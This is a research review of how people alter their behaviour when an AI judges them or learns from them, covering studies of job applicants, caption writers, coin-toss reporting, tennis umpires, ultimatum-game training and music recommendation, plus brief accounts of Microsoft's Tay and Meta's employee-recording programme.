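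People can also hold back without using a chatbot any less, which a traffic count would miss. Someone worried about their drinking could ask about "a friend", leave out how much they drink, or use a temporary chat that the company promises not to train on. A company that trains a model on the remaining logs would then learn more from people who don't mind the logging than from those who do, much as observers standing close to the baboons recorded the tolerant ones more often than the shy ones.

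A company could measure how much people hold back from a chatbot by randomly choosing which users' conversations it keeps or uses for training, telling each group plainly, and comparing what they disclose about sensitive and ordinary subjects. This would give a much clearer answer than asking people what they would tell a chatbot, which can't establish what they actually hold back. It would also be clearer than comparing conversations before and after a privacy scandal, since a big news story can change what people want to talk about, as the bombing did in 2013. To avoid keeping conversations it had promised to delete, the company could have software count personal details as people type and save only the totals. But some people would change what they typed because of the counting too, so the company would have to tell both groups about it and could measure only the additional effect of keeping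 the conversations.

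## Job applicants and workers judged by AI

Hospital staff washed their hands far more for an auditor in a white coat than for dispensers that logged every use. People may care more about human observers than about machines, but the auditor was also easier to notice, and staff may have thought the audit mattered more. To separate these explanations, researchers need to keep the task and the stakes the same and change only who people think is judging them. Hiring and paid online work are good settings for this, because an employer can truthfully tell one applicant that a person will assess them and another that an algorithm will.

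### How applicants describe themselves to an algorithm

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. The researchers found that people who expect an AI to assess them stress their analytical side and play down their intuition and emotions, a change they call the AI assessment effect.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. Half read that an AI would assess them and half that a person would. They then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" from 1 to 7. Those who expected an AI gave higher ratings to the analytical statements (an average of 6.00, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a person) and lower ratings to the intuitive ones (4.20, compared with 4.82).

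People lose nothing by exaggerating in an imaginary application, so Goergen and colleagues also used a real one. They told 1,789 people that their performance in a ranking task would decide whether they joined an exclusive pool of research participants. The task was to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first, 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed, and 26 if they all come last. People facing an algorithm ranked the analytical attributes higher, with a median total of 16, compared with 18 for those facing a person. The effect was small, and the type of assessor accounted for about one per cent of the variation in rankings.

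The field data are weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised two event-planning jobs on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and received 278 usable applications. On a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average when the assessor was an AI and 4.02 when it was a recruiter. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and they asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which invites them to adapt. They also surveyed 1,421 applicants who had played assessment games made by Equalture, a recruitment software company. Those who suspected more involvement by an algorithm said they had adjusted their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

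Another study comes closer to measuring baseline behaviour. Some of its 1,138 participants described themselves with no mention of an assessment, and their analytical score averaged 5.42. The average was 5.60 when the assessor was a human and 5.85 when it was an AI, so the AI shifted answers more than twice as far as the human did. The first group still knew that researchers would read their answers, so 5.42 only approximates how they would describe themselves with no observer.

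All these participants described themselves again at least four days later, this time with the other kind of assessor for some of them. Goergen and colleagues used their answers to estimate how AI assessment might change who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, then 27 per cent of participants would be selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The researchers chose 6 as an example, but other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

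Part of the 27 per cent figure is ordinary inconsistency, since some people would cross any cut-off from one week to the next even with the same assessor. Employers also usually have a fixed number of vacancies. If everyone raised their score by half a point for an AI, an employer hiring the ten highest scorers would still hire the same ten people. AI assessment changes who gets those jobs only if some applicants adapt more than others. The effect was stronger among younger people and no longer clear above the age of about 62, which is some evidence that they do.

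### The belief behind the effect

Participants seem to adapt because they think AI gives the most weight to analytical ability. In the college study, their average agreement with statements to this effect was 5.79 for an AI and 4.19 for a human. Those who held this belief more strongly also described themselves as more analytical, but the belief may not be the cause. For example, analytical people may tend to assume that everyone values analysis.

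Goergen and colleagues therefore tried to change the belief. In two experiments, each with more than 2,300 people, they repeated the ranking task and added a third group that also faced an algorithm but did a short writing exercise first. In the first experiment, the third group wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm could be wrong. Their median was 20, the same as for people facing a human, compared with 18 for people who faced the algorithm without the exercise. In the second experiment, the exercise included a statement that it was a misjudgement to think algorithms can't process emotion and intuition. The median was 19 for people who faced the algorithm without the exercise, 20 for people facing a human and 21 for the third group. The third group therefore presented themselves as less analytical than people did to a human.

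This is good evidence that beliefs about the assessor matter, because the answers changed while the assessor stayed the same. But the exercises had problems. Many more people dropped out when they had to write something (196 in the first experiment, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups), so those who stayed may have been more patient or more eager to please. The second exercise also changed behaviour more than belief. In a pretest with other people, it reduced the belief only to the level for a human assessor, yet the rankings went past the level for a human assessor. Participants may have taken the exercise as a hint that this algorithm wanted intuitive people.

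A simple model shows why a mistaken belief can distort behaviour as much as a correct one. Suppose an applicant's natural level on some trait is n, and they think that each extra unit they display is worth w to them. If exaggerating costs them (c/2)(a − n)² when they display a level a, their best choice is

a = n + w/c.

Only the applicant's belief about the trait's value appears in this formula. The weight the assessor actually gives the trait does not affect what the applicant displays, but it does affect whether exaggerating helps the applicant.

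Whether the common belief about AI is mistaken depends on the system. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool both scored the completed interviews. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting how the applicants' careers stood a year later. Avery and colleagues think the tool picks up soft skills and potential that recruiters miss. If so, applicants who hide their warmth from such a tool may lower their scores.

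The evidence for this is indirect, because career outcomes don't show what the tool rewarded. Most of the largest American companies use the same tool, so its scores may predict who gets hired partly because other employers rely on them.

AI screening can also favour things that have little to do with analysis or warmth. Research described by the University of Maryland (2026) found that candidates who wrote their application with the same AI system the employer used for screening were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own.

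Some applicants drop out instead of adapting. Avery and colleagues asked some job applicants to record answers to interview questions with no interviewer present. This cut the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points, compared with applicants who had no interview. A live online interview cut it by 17 points, but that group had only 94 people. The recorded interviews deterred women more than men and put off many of the best-qualified applicants. In a separate experiment, people said they expected more competition in a recorded interview and thought it less fair. The 45-point figure includes recordings for both human and AI assessors, so it measures the effect of the format and not of AI in particular. A model trained on the recordings would learn only from people who were willing to make them.

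### Captions written for ChatGPT

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, studied finished work instead of self-descriptions. In November 2024, they paid 208 people in the United States to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told a random half that ChatGPT would evaluate their captions and the other half that a person would. Both groups read the same criteria, that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. ChatGPT and three graduate students later graded every caption from both groups out of 9.

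| Average per caption | Written for a human | Written for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Time (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Contained pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Almog and colleagues used pasting as their main sign that someone had used an outside tool, such as a chatbot. Pasted captions took about a third as long as typed ones. When the researchers looked at pasted and typed captions separately, captions written for ChatGPT no longer took less time than the others, so people who typed their own captions for ChatGPT were not noticeably rushing.

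The increase in pasting is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Twenty-six people, who each pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, produced about three-quarters of all the pasted captions, so the comparison depends heavily on how many of them happened to be in each group.

The effect on quality depends on how one measures it. Both ChatGPT and the students gave higher grades to longer captions. Among captions of the same length, both gave lower grades to those written for ChatGPT, by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation. But people also wrote more for ChatGPT, so comparing captions of equal length may mean comparing different kinds of people. Someone who writes 250 characters for a human may be unusually keen, whereas that length is about average for someone writing for ChatGPT. An employer who wants good captions would care more about the overall grades, but on those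 the graders disagreed. ChatGPT preferred the captions written for humans, while the students slightly preferred the ones written for ChatGPT.

People might take less care over their captions if they expected ChatGPT to be a lenient grader. The researchers ruled this out by basing bonuses on rank. A caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30 per cent for its picture, among captions judged by the same kind of evaluator. If ChatGPT gave every caption two extra points, the same captions would still win. With a fixed pass mark of, say, 7 out of 10, two extra points would let people pass with less effort.

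Even with a ranking, people may put in less effort if they think ChatGPT can't tell a good caption from a mediocre one, because extra work would then do little to improve their chances of a bonus, however many were available. Participants may also have cared more about a person's opinion. When asked how happy a high score from their evaluator made them, apart from the money, they averaged 4.41 out of 5 for a human and 4.09 for ChatGPT.

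Almog and colleagues suggest that participants kept their captions short for human evaluators because they thought people prefer concise writing. This is a guess, because the researchers did not ask participants what they thought each evaluator wanted. If they did think people prefer brevity, they were mistaken, since an extra 100 characters raised the grades given by students by about one point and those given by ChatGPT by only half a point.

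The evaluator in this experiment was GPT-4o, and people's ideas about what a chatbot notices have probably changed since 2024. Later studies have tested related questions instead of repeating the experiment with a newer model. In Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who knew a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on AI advice used it 14 per cent less than workers without that concern, and the difference stayed stable over 50 rounds. This supports the idea that people paste less for a human evaluator because they worry about how it looks.

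### Cheating when a machine takes the report

Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, tested concern about other people's opinions more directly. They asked 468 people in Zurich, mostly working from home, to toss a coin ten times and report the results. Each successful toss earned two Swiss francs, and nobody could check whether a particular person had lied. If everyone is honest, about half of the tosses will be successful. If people report a successful share p, and nobody lies to their own disadvantage, the share of unsuccessful tosses that they misreport is

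m = 2p − 1.

For example, if people report 62 per cent successes, they have lied about 24 per cent of their unsuccessful tosses.

People who phoned a human experimenter misreported 7.6 per cent of their unsuccessful tosses, and those who typed to one in a chat misreported 11.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure was 23.4 per cent for an online form and 20.2 per cent for an automated phone system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. Reporting to a person therefore seems to have mattered more than whether people spoke or typed, and the recorded voices did little to reduce misreporting.

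The lies people told also suggest that they worried about looking dishonest. Honest tossing produces eight or more successes 5.5 per cent of the time. People reported such results 8.4 per cent of the time to a human and 20.9 per cent of the time to a machine, but they reported six or seven successes about equally often to both. In a second experiment, people could choose how to report. Those who had claimed more successes in an earlier round were more likely to choose the online form.

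In every version of this experiment, though, a human experimenter handled the results and paid the participants. The machine took the report but didn't judge it. Participants were more honest because they were talking to a person when they had to decide whether to lie, even though that person could do nothing about a lie. This fits the hospital evidence, where staff washed their hands less often soon after the auditor left.

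### Tennis umpires under electronic review

In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge an umpire's call on whether a ball was in or out. Hawk-Eye, a camera system, reconstructs where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. The stadium screen shows the result, so everyone watching sees when a wrong call is reversed. Hawk-Eye had already been recording balls at some tournaments, and television commentators could use it to expose mistakes. The new rule therefore added a formal review to an existing record, much as software review did for police body cameras.

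Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 matches from before players could challenge umpires' calls with 589 from afterwards. In a November 2026 revision, they estimate that the umpires' error rate on balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, from about 14 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of roughly 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5, so the change may be due to chance. An earlier version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), concluded that umpires had become more accurate, and Kellogg Insight reported an 8 per cent fall in mistakes. The new estimate is about the same size, but the researchers no longer treat it as an established improvement.

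They found a clearer change in the kind of mistake umpires made. For balls landing up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. For balls landing up to 20 millimetres inside, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. On fast serves within 20 millimetres of the line, which are especially hard to judge, the overall error rate rose by 7.3 points.

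The rules of tennis may explain why. If umpires wrongly call a ball in during a rally, reversing the call normally settles who won the point. If they wrongly call it out, they stop a rally that should have continued, and the chair umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it. The players may dispute that decision too. Calling a doubtful ball in avoids this problem. Umpires also adjusted during matches, calling more close balls in after an "out" call was reversed and fewer in after an "in" call was reversed. The first adjustment was larger.

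These matches were not part of a randomised trial. When the researchers included only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. The study also can't show that umpires reacted specifically to a machine, because a human panel reversing calls as quickly and publicly might have had the same effect. American major-league baseball introduced a similar challenge system in 2026, and Almog and colleagues cite early findings that its umpires also briefly adjust their calls after a reversal. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) can examine this on a much larger scale, with more than four million calls and 8,447 challenges.

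The direction of the shift still helps explain how review changes behaviour. An umpire who only wanted to be accurate would have no reason to prefer one kind of mistake. The review system made one kind cause umpires more trouble than the other, and they seem to have responded to that difference. A model trained on their calls after 2006 would learn which kind of mistake they preferred as well as where they thought the ball had landed.

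AI review may also change how often people submit work and how much they submit at once. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, introduced an AI reviewer in 2025 that comments on proposed changes before a human decides whether to accept them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) found that people at first submitted more changes to projects that adopted it. Later they submitted fewer and smaller changes. Programmers may have broken up their work because they thought an AI would assess small pieces more favourably. But the reviewer also gives feedback within minutes, which makes small pieces more convenient to submit whatever programmers believe about AI.

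### Telling people what the system scores

If applicants adapt to a mistaken belief about AI, an employer could correct it by telling them what the system measures. Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City already require some openness about AI assessment. But telling applicants only that an AI will assess them may cause the effect that Goergen and colleagues found, because applicants have to guess what it measures. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), a practical article for employers by Goergen and colleagues, recommends "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates, along with regular checks for whether candidates have begun to present themselves in similar ways.

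Leaving the final decision to a human helps only partly. In another of the ranking experiments, with 2,330 people, the median was 18 with an AI assessor, 20 with a human assessor, and 19 when an AI did the early rounds and a human made the final choice.

The captioning experiment suggests that telling people the criteria may not be enough. Both groups knew that their captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, but they still wrote differently for ChatGPT and for a human. People who are told to be "interesting" still have to guess what a particular evaluator finds interesting.

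Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, tested a much fuller disclosure. In their experiment, 170 German students each privately drew a numbered card from an urn and reported the number. One winner per session would receive 15 euros per point reported, up to 90 euros for a six. The researchers had filled the urn almost entirely with twos, and all but one student drew a two, so nearly every higher report was a lie.

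A person or a computer checked the winner's report, using the same rules. Higher reports were more likely to be checked, and bigger lies were more likely to be penalised. A student who drew a two had a 20 per cent chance of a penalty for reporting a four and a 40 per cent chance for reporting a six. Some students knew these rules in advance, while the others knew only that a person or a computer would decide.

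| Auditor and rules | Honest | Smaller lie | Claimed a six | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, disclosed | 52% | 35% | 13% | 3.06 |
| Machine, disclosed | 51% | 39% | 10% | 3.17 |
| Human, hidden | 60% | 19% | 21% | 3.21 |
| Machine, hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% | 4.16 |

Students who knew the rules behaved almost the same towards a human and a machine, but those who didn't were more than twice as likely to claim a six to the machine as to the human. Each group had only 38 to 48 students, so the study could have missed a moderate difference when the rules were disclosed. The main statistical tests compared only the students who lied, about 20 in each group, but the average reports, which include the honest students, follow the same pattern.

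Disclosure therefore seems to have removed most of what was special about the machine, but about half of the students still lied to it. They told smaller lies, perhaps because knowing the rules let them work out that smaller lies were safer.

The same could happen in hiring. If an employer announces that an AI looks for signs of empathy in a written statement, many applicants will write something empathetic, and the statement will reveal less about who they are. This is less of a problem with a programming test that measures whether the code works, because applicants can do little with that information except practise. An employer that disclosed which language model screens its applications would give applicants a good reason to rewrite theirs with that model. Goergen and colleagues challenged what participants believed about an algorithm but did not give them its real scoring criteria, so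 their experiments don't show how large these effects would be.

Telling applicants the criteria can make the competition among them fairer, even when it encourages them to exaggerate. In the formula above, an applicant exaggerates by w/c, where w is how much they think the trait is worth and c is how hard they find it to exaggerate. Without disclosure, w varies between applicants, and those with a well-informed friend or a paid coach may guess it better. Disclosure brings these estimates closer together. Applicants would still differ in c, because some people find it much easier than others to write convincingly about an empathy they don't have. An employer can reduce that advantage only by scoring something harder to fake.

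## People who know that a system is learning from them

Job applicants and tennis umpires adapted to systems that judged them. When a system also learns from what people do, they have another reason to act differently, because they can influence how it later treats them or others. Acting partly to shape what an observer learns is called teaching behaviour. Lauren Treiman, a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis, noticed that she swiped quickly past certain social media videos so that the app would show her fewer like them. Her observation inspired a series of experiments, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

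### Turning down money to train an AI

The experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one person, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, neither receives anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. But responders tend to reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total. According to one prominent theory, low offers make them angry enough to punish the proposer at their own expense.

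In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) gave 213 people the responder's role. Each answered 24 offers of $1 to $6 from a $10 pot, half of them from an AI and half from another person. The researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair. They told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training.

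The people training the AI accepted fewer unfair offers than the others did (t = 2.62, P = 0.01) but about as many fair ones (t = −0.55, P = 0.58). Here t is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat a value beyond about 2 in either direction as statistically significant. The effect of training differed significantly between unfair and fair offers (P = 0.003). Acceptance did not clearly depend on whether the offer came from an AI or a person, although most earlier studies had found people more willing to accept unfair offers from a machine. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their anonymous silhouettes provoked less emotion than a partner participants could see.

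The researchers paid participants 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so someone who rejected all the unfair offers gave up only about 5 cents on average. The follow-up session would pay 15 per cent. If an AI learned to offer $5 instead of $2, the participant would gain 45 cents in a round that counted towards payment. Rejecting low offers could therefore have made financial sense.

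A second experiment, with 335 people, tested this by adding a group whose choices would train an AI that only other participants would meet. This group also accepted fewer unfair offers than people who heard nothing about training, and did not differ clearly from those who expected to meet the AI themselves (P = 0.69). The table converts the published t values into rough differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much acceptance rates vary from person to person.

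| Group, compared with no training | Acceptance of unfair offers | Acceptance of fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, would meet the AI | 0.36 lower (P = 0.01) | 0.08 higher (P = 0.58) |
| Second experiment, would meet the AI | 0.62 lower (P < 0.001) | 0.47 lower (P < 0.001) |
| Second experiment, only others would meet it | 0.69 lower (P < 0.001) | 0.29 lower (P = 0.04) |

In the second experiment, people training an AI also accepted fewer of the "fair" offers. Most of this difference came from $4 offers, which are less than an even split. Someone who wants an AI to share equally has a reason to refuse $4, so participants may have drawn the line between fair and unfair differently from the researchers. But people in the first experiment accepted $4 equally often whether or not they were training an AI, and it is not clear why the two experiments differ.

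### Teaching, or feeling watched

The second experiment makes simple self-interest an unlikely explanation. Treiman and colleagues think that people genuinely want AI to be fair, but they also mention that participants may have acted out of reciprocity, training the AI well for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. Running the experiment without a follow-up session could test this, because nobody could then expect a favour in return.

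Participants may also have rejected unfair offers because they felt observed, since the reminder on their screens was a picture of a webcam. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, one of which omitted the webcam. People training the AI in that experiment still gave up money to make it fairer. This weakens the explanation without ruling it out, because they still knew that a system would use their choices. A more direct test would add a group whose choices an AI records and analyses but never learns from. If that group rejected just as many unfair offers, feeling observed could explain the rejections without any intent to teach the AI.

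The researchers did not ask participants why they chose as they did. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool suggests that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for the future. If so, the AI would still learn from altered behaviour, but the participants would not be deliberately teaching it.

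Participants in the 2024 research came back two or three days later and played again. The researchers told them that they were no longer training an AI, but those who had trained one in the first session kept playing the same way. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

The first session took only about five minutes, which is not long to form a habit. People may have remembered how they played and wanted to be consistent. Or training the AI may have changed their preferences, by making them think about what they would accept, and they saw no reason to lower their standard afterwards. A different task could help to distinguish a habit from a change in preference, because a habit of pressing "reject" should not affect how someone divides up chores, but a stricter view of fairness might.

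Hospital staff, by contrast, returned to their usual handwashing within an hour of the auditor leaving. One likely reason is that washing takes effort every time, while a responder who has settled on a minimum offer can apply it again without thinking. People who have already trained a system may not return to their earlier behaviour when the training is turned off, so measuring them then may not give a true baseline.

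### When fairness costs the teacher more

In the experiments so far, the AI would later make offers, so participants who rejected low offers could expect better ones in future. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) removed this advantage. Participants again responded to offers, but they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they or other participants would make in the follow-up session. An AI that had learned to accept $1 would let the proposer keep $9. Participants who expected to make those proposals and wanted the most money should therefore have accepted every low offer, both for the immediate payment and to teach the AI to accept low offers from them.

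Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this to mean that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The rejections are good evidence that participants weren't maximising their earnings, but weaker evidence that they were relying on intuition. The researchers assume that intuitive choices follow social norms and deliberate ones aim at personal gain. But someone could also think carefully, decide that an AI should not put up with unfair treatment, and pay a few cents to teach it that. Their choices would look the same as those of someone who rejected the offers out of irritation.

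People seem less willing to teach fairness when they benefit from unfairness. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide the money and the other has no say. Each dictator made 30 choices between two possible splits. A real machine-learning algorithm then used those choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st round, and its prediction determined what both players were paid for that round.

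The researchers told some dictators that their choices would also train the algorithm for a future pair of participants. They told others this too, and that they would later receive a payment that depended on what the future pair earned. Neither group chose more fairly. Dictators did so only when this later payment had a 50 per cent chance of being the receiver's share instead of the dictator's. They then gave up some of their own money more often to increase the total or reduce inequality, and the change was too large to be explained by maximising expected earnings alone.

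This result may be compatible with the finding that people will train an AI to be fair to strangers, because the two experiments made different comparisons. All of Klockmann and colleagues' dictators knew that they were training an algorithm, and the researchers varied only who would feel the consequences. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about the training with people who did not. Knowing about the training may change behaviour, and the number of strangers it affects may make little further difference.

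The roles also differ in that an unfair split hurts a responder who is offered $2 but benefits a dictator. Asking the same people to train an AI in both roles would show whether they teach one standard of fairness or whichever standard suits their position. A system that learns from both landlords and tenants, for example, could be taught opposite standards by people who would all describe themselves as fair.

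### People who skip the notice

The webcam and its caption reminded participants in every round of the 2023 experiments that they were training an AI. An ordinary website is more likely to mention it once, in a notice that many visitors never open. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested something closer to an ordinary website's notice by giving some participants the chance to opt into AI training and to read how their data would train an AI for future participants.

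Most people opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who did not know about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a long notice and a short one produced similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes the data only if they engage with what they are told. But participants chose whether to read about how the system would use their choices. Those who did may also mind more about a bad offer, and might have rejected it even without the notice. Requiring a random half of participants to read the information would separate the effect of reading it from differences between people who choose to read it and people who don't.

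When only some users know that a system is learning from them, its training data mixes their behaviour with everyone else's. Suppose that a fifth of users read a notice about the training and accept 30 per cent of $2 offers, while the rest accept 50 per cent. A model trained on everyone would learn a rate of 46 per cent, which describes neither group. A developer who recorded who had opened the notice could tell the two groups apart, but would still have to decide which behaviour to copy. That decision might depend on whether those who read the notice were better informed or just unusual.

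### Steering a music player

Someone training an AI to be fair may want everyone to benefit, but feedback on recommendations usually benefits mainly the person who gives it, and people can give it with every click. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built their own music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* to test whether listeners act with future recommendations in mind.

The researchers analysed data from 657 people, each of whom listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player chose songs at random, whatever the listener did. This mattered because, on a real service, a change in behaviour also changes the songs that follow, so it is hard to separate a listener's strategy from their reaction to different music.

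At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study's purpose was to find out what music the general population likes. Before the second session, one group heard that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and a third heard nothing new. All this information should influence listeners who want better recommendations, but not those who simply react to each song.

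The table shows the main differences per session, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The comparison group for the first two rows heard nothing about how the algorithm learned, and the comparison group for the other rows did not expect recommendations.

| What participants heard | Behaviour | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes count more | Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | +1.5 to +4.3 |
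| Listening time counts more | Likes and dislikes | −3.0 | −4.4 to −1.6 |
| They would get recommendations | Likes and dislikes | +3.6 | +2.2 to +5.0 |
| They would get recommendations | Skips within five seconds | +3.0 | +1.1 to +4.9 |
| They would get recommendations | Other clicks on the player | +6.9 | +1.8 to +12.0 |

People who thought that likes and dislikes counted more than listening time rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who thought the reverse rated 6.4. People who expected recommendations also spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information, much as people in the ultimatum game sacrificed a few cents.

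The changes in listening time that Cen and colleagues had hoped to see were less clear. If people were using time as a signal, they should have stayed longer on songs they wanted more of and left the others sooner, making their listening times more varied. The variation increased somewhat in the group told about listening time and fell in the group told about likes, but neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

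### Steering or following instructions

Participants may have pressed "like" more often because the instructions mentioned likes. Researchers call this a demand effect, in which people do what they think the experimenters want. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group gave fewer likes even though its instructions did not mention likes. They add that people who expected recommendations also clicked more on parts of the player that nobody had pointed out to them.

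The reply is more convincing for the recommendations than for the information about the algorithm. If participants used likes to steer what they would hear later, information about likes should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. Participants who expected no recommendations seem to have followed the information about as readily, as they would if they were partly just being cooperative. They may also have carried over habits from services they already use, as the researchers suggest, or wanted to help the study learn the public's taste. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

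The effect of expecting recommendations is more convincing, and it was larger among people with more to gain. Those who used music recommendation services more than once a week gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, while everyone else gave 1.5 more. Age affected how participants changed their behaviour more than how much they changed it. Those under 35 mostly skipped songs faster, while older participants gave more ratings and clicked more on other controls. A service that learned only from skips would therefore get clearer signals from its younger users.

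In a survey afterwards, 53 per cent of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. Cen and colleagues also asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them elsewhere. Across ten runs, ChatGPT classified an average of 47 per cent of the written answers as clear cases of strategic behaviour, 28 per cent as showing none and 25 per cent as unclear.

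That 47 per cent is a rough figure. ChatGPT's classifications varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also suggested examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up to get more like it, so people may have said they do this even if they don't do it often. The answers are more useful for showing the different things people try to achieve.

Some participants wanted to help the system learn their tastes. One hated a Blink-182 song but clicked "like" anyway to get more punk music, saying "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others avoided giving a thumbs-up to songs they enjoyed because they did not want a feed full of similar ones. Several used private browsing or separate accounts so that a friend's link would not affect their recommendations. One deliberately gave YouTube misleading signals by clicking "like" on things they disliked and leaving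 videos running in an empty room.

A system that takes these actions at face value will make different mistakes. It will wrongly conclude that the punk fan likes that song, but it may well recommend the bands they wanted. It will underestimate how much the person who withholds a thumbs-up enjoys the song, though it may correctly learn not to play ten more like it. The person who leaves videos running does not want it to learn anything reliable. When people act to teach a system, the record of their behaviour can therefore become less accurate about what they enjoy now but more useful for deciding what to offer them next. Cen and colleagues did not test whether people who steer their recommendations end up with better ones.

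### Higher stakes and other lessons

People accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that participants might be less willing to teach fairness if it cost them dollars. But small stakes are fairly realistic for social media feeds, where people give up almost nothing by liking a song or swiping past a video. The experiments are a poorer guide to settings where each action has serious consequences for the person.

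Treiman suggests, for example, that people helping to train a self-driving car might drive unusually carefully. The car would then learn to stop at yellow lights, which could be dangerous in a city like St. Louis, where the drivers behind it expect to go through. But drivers in a hurry also have a strong reason to drive as usual, and the ultimatum game gives little indication of which motive would be stronger.

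The game also has an obvious standard of fairness, whereas in other settings people disagree about what a system should learn. Those deciding who should receive a kidney, for instance, may prioritise the longest wait, the youngest patient or the most urgent case. If each exaggerated their choices to influence an AI, the result could depend on who exaggerated most.

Teaching also depends on what people think the system does with their behaviour. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn from them. A proposer that tries to earn as much as possible would learn from rejections to offer more. An AI that tries to minimise the participants' earnings might learn to make low offers, because people reject them and earn nothing, so well-meaning participants could have taught it the wrong lesson.

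Some users deliberately teach a system to behave badly. Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations with users, who trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic. Tay began posting offensive tweets, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours, as Treiman and colleagues recount.

Without a comparison group, the Tay case can't show how many users would have posted the same things if the chatbot hadn't been learning. But it does show that people who teach a system don't always make it fairer. Public attention may explain why Tay's users behaved differently from participants in the ultimatum game, since Tay's users could see their success immediately and share it, while the participants had no audience. The experiments also took the same number of choices from each person. On an open platform, a few determined users can contribute far more than everyone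 else, so a system could learn mainly from them even if most people would have taught it something better.

People can also influence a system by withholding data from it. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) examine how contributors to the image site Unsplash respond when their works become training data for commercial AI in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*. They point out that creators can restrict access to existing work, make different things, or stop creating altogether. Unlike a dislike, a photograph that was never taken gives the system no record that someone objected.

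## Meta's recording of employees' computer use

Employees have less choice about being recorded by their employer than photographers have about putting new pictures on the internet. On 21 April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told its American staff that new software on their work computers would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. It called the programme the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Meta wanted to train AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, and its models still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A memo told employees that they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

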